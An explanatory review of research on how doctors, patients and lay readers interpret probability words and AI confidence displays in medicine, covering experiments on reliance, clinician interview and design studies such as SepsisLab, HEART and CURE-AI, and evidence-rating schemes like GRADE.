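Doctors and chatbots often describe risks in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which people translated a total of 145 such terms into percentages. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk and "very likely" to mean 84%, but individual answers varied widely. On European medicine leaflets, "rare" officially means that a side effect occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 users, so someone who reads it as 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

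Experts also disagree about what these words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a Scottish study of people who use avalanche forecasts and professionals who write them. Users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, and one thought it meant that eight slopes in 100 would avalanche. A possible reason is that some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. A doctor could also regard a 10% chance of death as high and call it "likely", while the patient takes the word to mean well above 50%.

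*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews suggesting that each person uses a probability word such as "unlikely" fairly consistently, but that people differ from one another. Other studies dispute that each person is consistent, because the meaning of a word can shift with how common the event is. An "unlikely" cold may suggest a higher probability than an "unlikely" stroke.

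One remedy is to publish a table that assigns a range of percentages to each word. *Verbal probabilities* compared readers' interpretations of seven phrases with American intelligence agencies' official definitions. The two matched reasonably well overall and almost perfectly for "roughly even chance", but less well for "likely" and "unlikely". Readers also interpreted "almost no chance" as more probable than its definition, and "almost certainly" as less probable. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that studies of the UN climate panel's terms also found interpretations closer to 50% than the definitions. Giving readers the table only slightly improved their agreement with it.

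For a patient, this pull towards the middle would make "almost certain to survive" sound more worrying than the doctor intended, and "almost no chance" more hopeful. Stating the number avoids this problem, but it can't correct a bad estimate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive numerical estimates are often overconfident.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's answer

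A chatbot usually shows no confidence figure, so readers have to judge from its wording whether to believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the study, 301 members of the American public each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

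| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities were much more informative.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly due to the study's design. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time, and readers used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better. This doesn't explain the low AUCs, because a reader who overestimates the chance that each answer is right could still rank the answers correctly.

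In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers gave much lower estimates to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". They also found longer explanations more convincing. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A detailed account of why a patient will probably survive may therefore reassure a family without giving them any better reason to believe the prediction.

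Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the second experiment, using only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better than with the default explanations. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to find a better one. A doctor who reads "low confidence" is in a better position than these participants if there is a test to order or a colleague to ask.

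Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave participants a way to check. They asked 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions, with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

- **A score for the whole answer**, which made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model.
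- **A score for each step of the reasoning**, which also reduced their confidence and made them check other sources less.
- **Shading on each word**, darker where the model had been less certain of the word, which made people agree with the model more.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The second result is the most troubling, because participants seem to have relied on the model's description of its own uncertainty instead of checking. A more detailed display doesn't guarantee more careful reading, though the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in results, since the displays also differed in design and in how the researchers obtained the scores.

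### Confidence labels that are right or wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 lay people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight of the 20, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the remaining five, the AI's confidence was medium.

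Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label was helpful and by 2 points when it was misleading. With misleading labels, people more often accepted wrong answers that came with high confidence and rejected right ones that came with low confidence. The second effect was especially large. The researchers' index for it is above 1 when people stuck with their own wrong answer more often than they switched to the AI's right one. The index was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

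Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but calibration normally describes a whole set of predictions. A calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and this study would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 20-point gap is therefore closer to the benefit of labels that never mislead than to the benefit a calibrated medical model could provide. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

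### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A hospital could also tell doctors how often a system has been right, overall or for patients like the current one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared these options with a confidence score. They recruited 272 Americans online, without selecting for medical expertise, and asked them to guess from a few facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after each one whether their answer was correct.

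The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the eight errors so that four had suitably low confidence scores and four had misleadingly high ones. The last two columns of the table show how often people followed the AI in these two situations. The figures are estimates for a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right, calculated from the study's regression results.

| What participants saw | Average score | Followed wrong advice, AI unsure | Followed wrong advice, AI confident |
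|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | 61% | 85% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 49% | 94% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 47% | 91% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't significantly improve people's scores, which makes sense because "right 80% of the time" applies equally to every case and can't help anyone decide which answers to reject. Showing the AI's confidence score or its accuracy on similar people raised scores significantly compared with having no AI, but only by one or two correct answers in 40. People shown the accuracy on similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the AI's answer, a difference that chance could explain.

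*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad et al., 2026) applies these results to physicians. It recommends telling them how well a system did on similar past cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that description. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar people followed its advice more often than people who saw only its answer (91% against 85%). They followed it slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

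The display could hardly have helped in those four cases, because the researchers had picked cases in which the two figures were both high or both low. Whenever the confidence score was misleadingly high, the accuracy on similar people was also above 80%. The experiment shows that information about the individual case is more useful than an overall average. It doesn't show that past performance is a better guide than a confidence score, or that either protects people from confident errors.

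It's also uncertain how far the results apply to doctors. Participants' decisions improved although they didn't report understanding the AI better, so Wang suggests that people learn how much to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. But the participants got immediate feedback on every case, while a doctor who acts on a five-year survival estimate may never learn what happened to the patient.

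People can know a system's overall accuracy and still rely on it too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, although copying every answer would probably have brought them much closer to 76%. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

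The format of stated uncertainty may matter too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues. Expressing the model's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 cases", helped users rely on the model more appropriately and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first opinion.

### Clinicians' decisions with and without the AI's uncertainty

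Clinicians know more about their task than these participants did, but they make both kinds of error too. In the 2021 pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's output. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

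A study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found mainly under-reliance on the AI. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the right answer in only 10% of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of 569 cases, which the researchers see as doctors standing by their own judgement. But they gave up a right answer in the other 14%, so they were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

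Clinicians' reported trust in a tool can differ from how they act on its advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave some AI tools lower trust ratings than a well-known scoring rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI's advice. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for recording clinicians' decisions.

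*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of thirty American pharmacists who checked photographs of filled prescriptions against a reference image and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with an AI's help. For half of the pharmacists, chosen at random, the AI showed only whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a chart of the spread of its predictions. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

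| Situation | Prescriptions per pharmacist | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

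Pharmacists who were shown the AI's uncertainty resisted its bad advice more often, but they also rejected more correctly filled prescriptions when its advice was good. Overall, they made slightly fewer correct decisions than pharmacists who were not shown it.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the display protects against advice to approve the wrong drug, the most dangerous error. The evidence for this is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

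The balance between caught errors and unnecessary rejections would also be different in a real pharmacy, because the experiment used the wrong drug in 24% of cases, whereas Lester and colleagues put the real error rate at 1.5%. Suppose that an AI gives good advice on 1,000 prescriptions, 15 of them misfilled, and that pharmacists respond as they did in the experiment. Showing the AI's uncertainty would then lead them to catch less than one more misfilled prescription and make about 50 more unnecessary rejections. Lester and colleagues consider extra checks worthwhile if they keep patients from getting the wrong medicine. Preventing one serious error may well justify 50 extra checks, though staff in a busy pharmacy might find them harder to accept.

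### When the AI declines to answer

A system can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a warning. Developers often evaluate such systems by assuming that doctors will then decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

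The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. For each cause, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a notice that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

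Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on conditions the AI got wrong. Seeing the wrong predictions reduced this to 50%. Replacing the predictions with a notice restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the notice were significantly more likely than those working alone to leave a patient's condition untreated. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

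When the AI reported nothing, some clinicians may have concluded that nothing was wrong. If so, the instructions didn't prevent it, even though all of the clinicians had first confirmed that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues warn that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. The system also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. Rules for abstaining, such as Barreñada and colleagues' minimum effective sample size, therefore need testing with doctors as well as with data.

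### Does stated uncertainty paralyse readers, or do they ignore it?

Lester and colleagues found that, in most situations, pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty decided faster than those who saw only its answer, which suggests that the uncertainty didn't paralyse them. The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were also about seven years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes a test in which nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. Showing where the AI was uncertain cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds and raised trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The display may have directed the physicians to the parts that needed checking. But the study didn't measure treatment decisions, and faster reviews with more trust are an improvement only if the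 physicians still catch the errors.

Some slowing down is desirable. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* describes an interview-based study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 lay people reasoned more deliberately and relied less on a model when they saw its uncertainty. The undertreatment in Jabbour's study is better evidence of harmful hesitation, but it came from withholding predictions, not from showing their uncertainty.

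*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* provides the best evidence that clinicians ignore uncertainty. When clinicians could see how certain the AI was, their confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 if it was certain and 7.69 if it wasn't. When they couldn't see this, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47, so showing the AI's certainty hardly changed the gap. Adding explanations to the AI's advice had a much larger effect, raising their confidence by about 12%. But a dermatologist who can examine the lesion may have good reasons to stay confident when an AI is unsure, and these figures don't show whether seeing the AI's certainty changed any diagnoses.

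In studies that recorded decisions, people usually responded to stated confidence, even when it was misplaced. The participants who guessed incomes and those who solved puzzles both followed wrong advice more often when the AI reported high confidence in it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found only two studies that showed clinicians an AI's certainty. The result was similar in one of them, where this information improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain. Hospitals that display confidence figures therefore have at least as much reason to worry that staff will believe badly calibrated figures as that staff will ignore them.

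## Interviews and design studies: what clinicians ask for

Experiments can only compare displays that someone has already designed. Developers who are still deciding what to put on the screen often interview a few clinicians, show them sketches or a prototype, and ask what they would do with the information.

### Sketches for a critical care unit

In an early interview study, *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five heart specialists and other critical care staff at a children's hospital for 30 to 40 minutes each. Four of the five had treated patients for more than ten years. The interviews were about a model, not yet in use, that uses data from a child's bedside monitor to continuously update the probability that the child's heart will stop in the next ten minutes.

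Each clinician saw three sketches of this risk over time. The first showed the estimate with its margin of error, the second used size to emphasise the more certain stretches, and the third used colour to mark the uncertain ones.

The researchers had registered their predictions before the interviews, and several were wrong. They expected clinicians to attribute uncertainty to the model and not to mention missing data, but all five mentioned missing data. They also expected a wide margin of error to make clinicians discount a change in risk, but all five said a rising risk would always make them reassess the child, however uncertain the figure. Five clinicians is a very small sample, but answers that contradict the interviewers' expectations are less likely to come from leading questions.

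All five clinicians wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk estimate or its uncertainty. Four said they paid less attention to a model when they knew of a problem with its data, such as a sensor that had fallen off. A nurse can't tell from a wide margin alone whether a sensor is loose, which takes seconds to fix, or the child is unlike any in the training data.

Harrigan and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy model is uncertain when the clinician is. Clinicians would find such a model easier to believe, but it would add little if its uncertainty always matched theirs, because a model's uncertainty is most useful in cases they think are clear.

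The clinicians' preferences were also an unreliable guide to which display would lead them to consider uncertainty. All five initially preferred the sketch with the margin of error, but when they discussed how it would affect treatment, they talked mainly about the risk alone. With the sketch that used size, which two of them found unintuitive, all five discussed how the risk and its uncertainty were related.

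### Why six clinicians disliked a sepsis alert

Clinicians who have used a model can describe problems that a sketch of one wouldn't reveal. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) spent about 35 minutes interviewing each of six clinicians, five physicians and a nurse, who had used Epic's sepsis model. Five of the six said they ignored its score.

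The six clinicians' main complaint was that the alerts came too late. One emergency physician estimated that a department relying on the model would be three to four hours behind its own doctors. This fits measurements of Epic's original model, which could hardly rank patients before treatment began. The clinicians also found the score hard to interpret and didn't know how to act on it. One said that neither a 10% nor a 90% score would necessarily change the decision. Epic's software showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew this.

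The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype that forecasts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a grey band around the forecast to show its uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. Before ordering a test, such as lactate, a doctor can click on it to see how much it would probably narrow the band.

SepsisLab calculates the band with a method similar to multiple imputation. To rank a test, it tries 500 possible results and averages the uncertainty that would remain after each. On past intensive care records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with the 9.6% that the system chose. Most of the results therefore added little for this model, even though doctors had ordered them. Because the system chose only among tests that doctors had ordered, the evaluation doesn't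 show how well it would choose among tests that nobody had ordered.

The same six clinicians tried the prototype with the records of ten past patients, in sessions of about 30 minutes. All six liked the forecast and the test recommendations, and some said the system felt less like a competitor because it left the diagnosis to them. One worried that it could show too much at once.

Another physician responded to the recommendations with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of good collaboration, but ordering tests so readily could also lead to unnecessary testing. SepsisLab recommends tests that would make its estimate more certain, whether or not they could move the patient across a decision threshold. It also shares a weakness with the Alzheimer's model and CURA, in that its rule for requesting more tests measures uncertainty by how close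 the risk is to 50%.

### The HEART interface

The HEART project is developing a model for patients recovering from heart surgery at Maine Medical Center in the United States, where about 1,200 adults have this surgery each year. Mazhude, Kramer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive Analytics in Cardiothoracic Care* that existing calculators use only what doctors know before the operation. HEART adds data from during and after surgery to predict complications such as stroke, kidney failure, prolonged ventilation and death. Some of the same researchers developed the feature sufficiency analysis that checks whether missing inputs could change a prediction.

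Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The HEART Interface*, describe how they designed the display with clinicians and AI experts over 16 months. They name missing data as a major source of uncertainty in the scores. The interface has two views:

- **The whole unit.** Each patient has coloured labels for the complications they are at risk of, with red for high risk, orange for moderate to high, and yellow for moderate. The screen normally hides minimal risks, but shows one in light blue if the uncertainty means that it might really be moderate.
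- **One patient.** Each complication has a bar with a percentage, a dot for the estimate and a line for its confidence interval. A dashed border means that the interval extends into another risk category.

Suppose moderate risk starts at 20%, and two patients each have a 12% risk of needing another operation. One has an interval from 8% to 16%, so the unit view shows nothing. The other has an interval from 5% to 30%, which crosses 20%, so a light blue label appears. The label marks uncertainty that could change the risk category. Staff don't have to judge whether an interval is wide, which the readers of van der Bles and colleagues' unemployment figures did poorly. This helps most if the category boundaries match the points where staff would act differently. But the extra labels could add to the alarm fatigue that the designers wanted to reduce.

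The team tested the interface with an expert walkthrough, in which specialists work through a design and comment on it. Walkthroughs are good at finding confusing labels and missing features, but researchers would have to observe nurses using the tool on the unit to learn whether a dashed border changes what a nurse does for a patient. In related fieldwork for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues examined working practices in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, staff attitudes to predictions and possible obstacles to using them.

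### What existing tools display

Most tools that doctors and patients can already use show much less. QRISK3, a British calculator, uses 21 facts about a person to estimate their risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It gives the risk as a percentage and as the number of people who would have a heart attack or stroke out of 100 with the same risk factors, drawn as rows of small figures. It also shows the risk for a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and the ratio between the two risks, which would be 2 for someone with a 12% risk if the healthy person's were 6%.

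The crowd of 100 conveys chance variation well, but QRISK3 doesn't show knowledge uncertainty. It gives no interval around the 12% and doesn't indicate how much the figure might have differed if another team had built the model. An interval that covered only sampling error would probably be narrow for most people, because the developers had millions of patient records. The choice of model could matter more, as it did for the women with ovarian tumours. A person with an unusual combination of illnesses sees the same kind of display as everyone else.

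QRISK3 is typical in giving a probability without an interval around it. A scoping review of papers published up to March 2024 found 130 clinical tools that were in use or publicly available. It counted 90 as expressing uncertainty, but 68 of these gave only a probability. Only a handful gave an interval.

Some tools don't make clear what their probability refers to. The review's example is a sleep apnoea calculator that displays "30.9%" and "low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep. An interval would be little help to someone who misunderstood which of these was meant. Labels such as "low risk" can be just as unclear. Only 35 tools had papers that explained how their category boundaries were chosen, and for 17 of those the choice was arbitrary.

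### CURE-AI: a system that asks for what is missing

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose that a system should turn its uncertainty into a suggestion about what to do next. Their example is a 65-year-old patient with diabetes and kidney disease who arrives at hospital mildly confused. The system calculates a high probability of high blood sugar but has too little data for the estimate to be reliable. It therefore gives no prediction and reports that the patient has had no metabolic panel (a standard set of blood tests) and that nobody has synced the patient's glucose monitor. It then prompts the clinician to order the panel urgently and sync the monitor.

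The rest of the example illustrates four other responses.

| Situation | System's response | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice conflicts with a hospital protocol | Follow the protocol, or alert a clinician if that seems risky | The blood tests show failing kidneys, so it adjusts the insulin dose to fit the kidney protocol |
| The data are complete but the outcome still varies | Accept the uncertainty and suggest no more tests | It can't predict exactly how the patient will respond to insulin |
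| The uncertainty is too great for the harm an error could do | Leave the decision to the clinician | The insulin could lower blood sugar dangerously, so a clinician sets the dose |
| There are too few measurements over time | Wait and reassess | It asks for a follow-up to see whether the dose is working |

CURE-AI is a design illustrated with a fictional patient, and Zikos and colleagues report no evaluation with real records or clinicians. They suggest a simulation on past records, then a study with clinicians, and say they would have to revise the idea if it didn't reduce unnecessary tests or breaches of protocol.

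The design also leaves open what the system should withhold. In the main example it withholds its prediction, but in a sample message elsewhere in the paper it tells the clinician that high blood sugar is "probable" and withholds only the treatment advice. A doctor with a confused patient would probably want to see the prediction.

The example is also unusually easy because the missing test, a metabolic panel, measures blood sugar and would make the prediction unnecessary. No blood test can do this for a survival estimate. A new result might move the estimate from 60% to 70%, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

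Another difficulty is deciding when to stop testing. CURE-AI treats uncertainty as natural variation if the uncertainty seems to come from chance, no inputs are missing, and the model's explanation of its prediction is stable. But a model with all its inputs can still be unreliable if it was built without an important one, or if its development data included few similar patients. The system might then report to a doctor that nothing more can be learned, even though a test the model doesn't use would help.

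### The reason, the trend and the next step

Participants in the interviews agreed on several points, although their experience was very different. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven had used decision support, but none that used AI, and the other three still charted observations on paper. They were therefore partly imagining what they would need, while the users of Epic's model were describing what had gone wrong.

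Clinicians in all three studies wanted explanations, but not always of the uncertainty. The critical care staff asked why the AI was uncertain, while most of the sepsis clinicians wanted to know why a score was high. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians raised the AI's level of certainty and possible bias. The Australians also saw two cases in which different methods explained the same correct alert differently, which didn't trouble them much as long as the alert was right. At the bedside, however, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is right, and the explanation may be one of the few things they can use to judge it.

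The critical care staff cared more about the trend than about any single score, and the sepsis clinicians also liked seeing the risk over time. But a trend can mislead when data are incomplete. If the man with the infection turns out to have high lactate, his estimated risk jumps from 17.6% to 40% when the result arrives, although he is no sicker than he was a minute earlier. The jump would look like a sudden deterioration on a graph unless the display marked the new result.

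Clinicians also wanted information they could act on, without the system deciding for them. SepsisLab and CURE-AI therefore suggest tests. HEART's developers chose to leave specific treatments to the care team.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that interview participants often mixed up "confidence" and "uncertainty", even though both terms were defined at the start. They correctly read a violin plot, which is wide where the model's estimates cluster and stretched out when they vary a lot. One participant said the model seemed "a lot more unsure" about a diagnosis whose estimates were spread out. Clinicians may therefore understand a plot more easily than a verbal label, at least when someone is there to explain it.

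Patients who advised Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. A group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, thought doctors should include this uncertainty when explaining a choice of treatment. These advisory groups were not a representative sample, and other patients may prefer not to be told.

### From preferences to better decisions

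Small interview studies can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as an explanation hidden so deep in the software that only one user in six knew about it. They can't establish how common an opinion is. The five critical care clinicians were a convenience sample, and the sepsis clinicians were recruited through colleagues and acquaintances. Even if the five had been chosen at random, their unanimous agreement would be compatible with only about half of all such clinicians sharing their view.

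Interviews also cannot show that a display improves care. The developers of the sepsis prototype interviewed the six clinicians whose complaints had shaped it, and nobody compared the clinicians' decisions with and without it. In the experiments, clinicians' ratings of a tool poorly predicted whether they followed its advice.

The request for reasons would be fairly easy to test. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians left more conditions untreated when they saw a notice that the AI had deferred to them, with no reason given. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a second notice that names the missing test, and count how often clinicians order it and how often they still leave the patient untreated.

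## Stating uncertainty that has no number: professional practice, trials and rules

When clinicians ask why a model is uncertain, the reason is sometimes one that no interval reflects. Developers can calculate how much an estimate would change with a different sample of patients, or with a different value for a missing blood test, because their records contain information about both. They can't calculate the effect of some other sources of uncertainty because the records contain no information about them.

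One such doubt is whether patients who weren't tested for lactate have high lactate as often as those who were. The 17.6% risk for the man with the serious infection assumes they do, but the records can't confirm it.

A hospital may also apply a model to a kind of patient its developers had no data on. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, describe a decision tree for heart disease that calls two groups "low risk". The developers had 1,519 records for one group and 19 for the other, which consisted of people aged 65 to 75 with an abnormal cholesterol ratio who drank less than a set amount. A statistician can calculate how much less certain the second result is. But if the data had included nobody over 65, the tree would still have put a 70-year-old in one of its groups, and any interval would have described the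 younger people in that group.

The third kind of doubt concerns factors that nobody recorded. Sivaprasad and Reiter looked at feedback from 44 users of OPIS, an online tool that predicts the chance of having a baby after fertility treatment. The 37 patients among them most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given something about them that the tool doesn't cover. OPIS doesn't include smoking or body mass index, both of which affect fertility. For one example patient, it displays a 35.04% chance after one cycle. A doctor could warn a heavy smoker that her chance is probably lower than the figure shown, but couldn't use the model to work out how much lower.

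### Whether every doubt can have a number

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. On this view, people can put a number on any doubt about a fact, because they reveal their beliefs in the bets they would accept. Suppose a doctor can choose between two tickets for the same prize. One wins if the man's lactate is high, and the other wins if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100. If the doctor has no preference between them when 45 of the balls are red, the doctor's probability of high lactate is 45%. The man's estimated risk of death is then 0.55 × 8% + 0.45 × 40%, or 22.4%.

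These beliefs have to follow the rules of probability. A doctor who put high lactate at 45% and normal lactate at 65% should be willing to pay 45p for a ticket that pays £1 if lactate is high, and 65p for one that pays £1 if it is normal. The two tickets would cost £1.10 and only one could win, so the doctor would lose 10p whatever the result.

There is also a practical reason to put numbers on doubts, since leaving one out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it doesn't affect the estimate. In its 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis, the European Food Safety Authority therefore asks experts to quantify the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can, using their own judgement where data are lacking, and to report separately any they can't quantify.

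The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty can't be measured as a probability. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. One bag contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first bag, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second bag can explain this, because anyone who thought red was less than 50% likely there should prefer that bag when betting on black. Savage's followers regard the preference as a mistake. Others take it as evidence that people reasonably care about how well supported a probability is, as well as its size.

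Another objection is that some doubts aren't about facts. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises a paper by Delacroix and colleagues, who distinguish missing knowledge from situations with several legitimate interpretations. Their example is a doctor who suspects domestic abuse. A system could be confident about the patient's symptoms but miss the social signs, and whether a question might endanger the patient is partly an ethical judgement. Delacroix and colleagues would like the system to suggest open-ended questions instead of displaying a score, and they want professions to decide together how systems should express such doubts.

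This example combines a question of fact with a value judgement. A doctor could estimate the probability that the patient is being abused, but that probability can't determine how much danger is acceptable in order to find out. The proposal is sensible for the value judgement, but Flynn reports no test of whether it leads to better decisions.

For the three doubts about the man, Ramsey's followers seem right about deciding, because a doctor who has to treat him now can't avoid acting as though high lactate had some probability. But their critics seem right about reporting, because nobody who sees only "22.4%" on the screen can tell that it came from one doctor's impression. Subjective probabilities are also easier to trust when the people who give them learn from feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while the specialists who estimated the chances of coma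 patients withdrawn from life support never learn whether they were right. A hospital that includes such a judgement in an estimate should therefore state whose it is and how much it changed the figure.

### GRADE: an estimate with a certainty rating

The World Health Organization and many other producers of medical guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to report an estimate and the quality of its evidence separately. Reviewers collect the studies on a question, calculate an estimate with an interval, and then rate their certainty in it on a four-level scale. The last column of the table shows the wording that GRADE's developers suggest for a treatment that seems to lower the number of deaths.

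| Certainty | Relation of the true effect to the estimate | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very probably close | "reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly very different | "probably reduces deaths" |
| Low | Possibly very different | "may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | Probably very different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Under GRADE, randomised trials of treatments start at high certainty and observational studies usually start at low. *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) starts observational studies of prognosis at high certainty, because following a group of patients is the natural way to find out how many die.

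Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating, each of which can cost one level or two:

- Risk of bias, for example because researchers left out patients who were still in hospital.
- Inconsistency between studies. Death rates among patients admitted with Covid-19 ranged from 8% to 46%.
- Indirectness, when the people studied differ from the people the estimate is for, as when doctors apply a 2020 Covid-19 model to vaccinated patients.
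- Imprecision, or too few patients or events. The small heart attack model had only 35 deaths.
- Publication bias, when studies with disappointing results remain unpublished.

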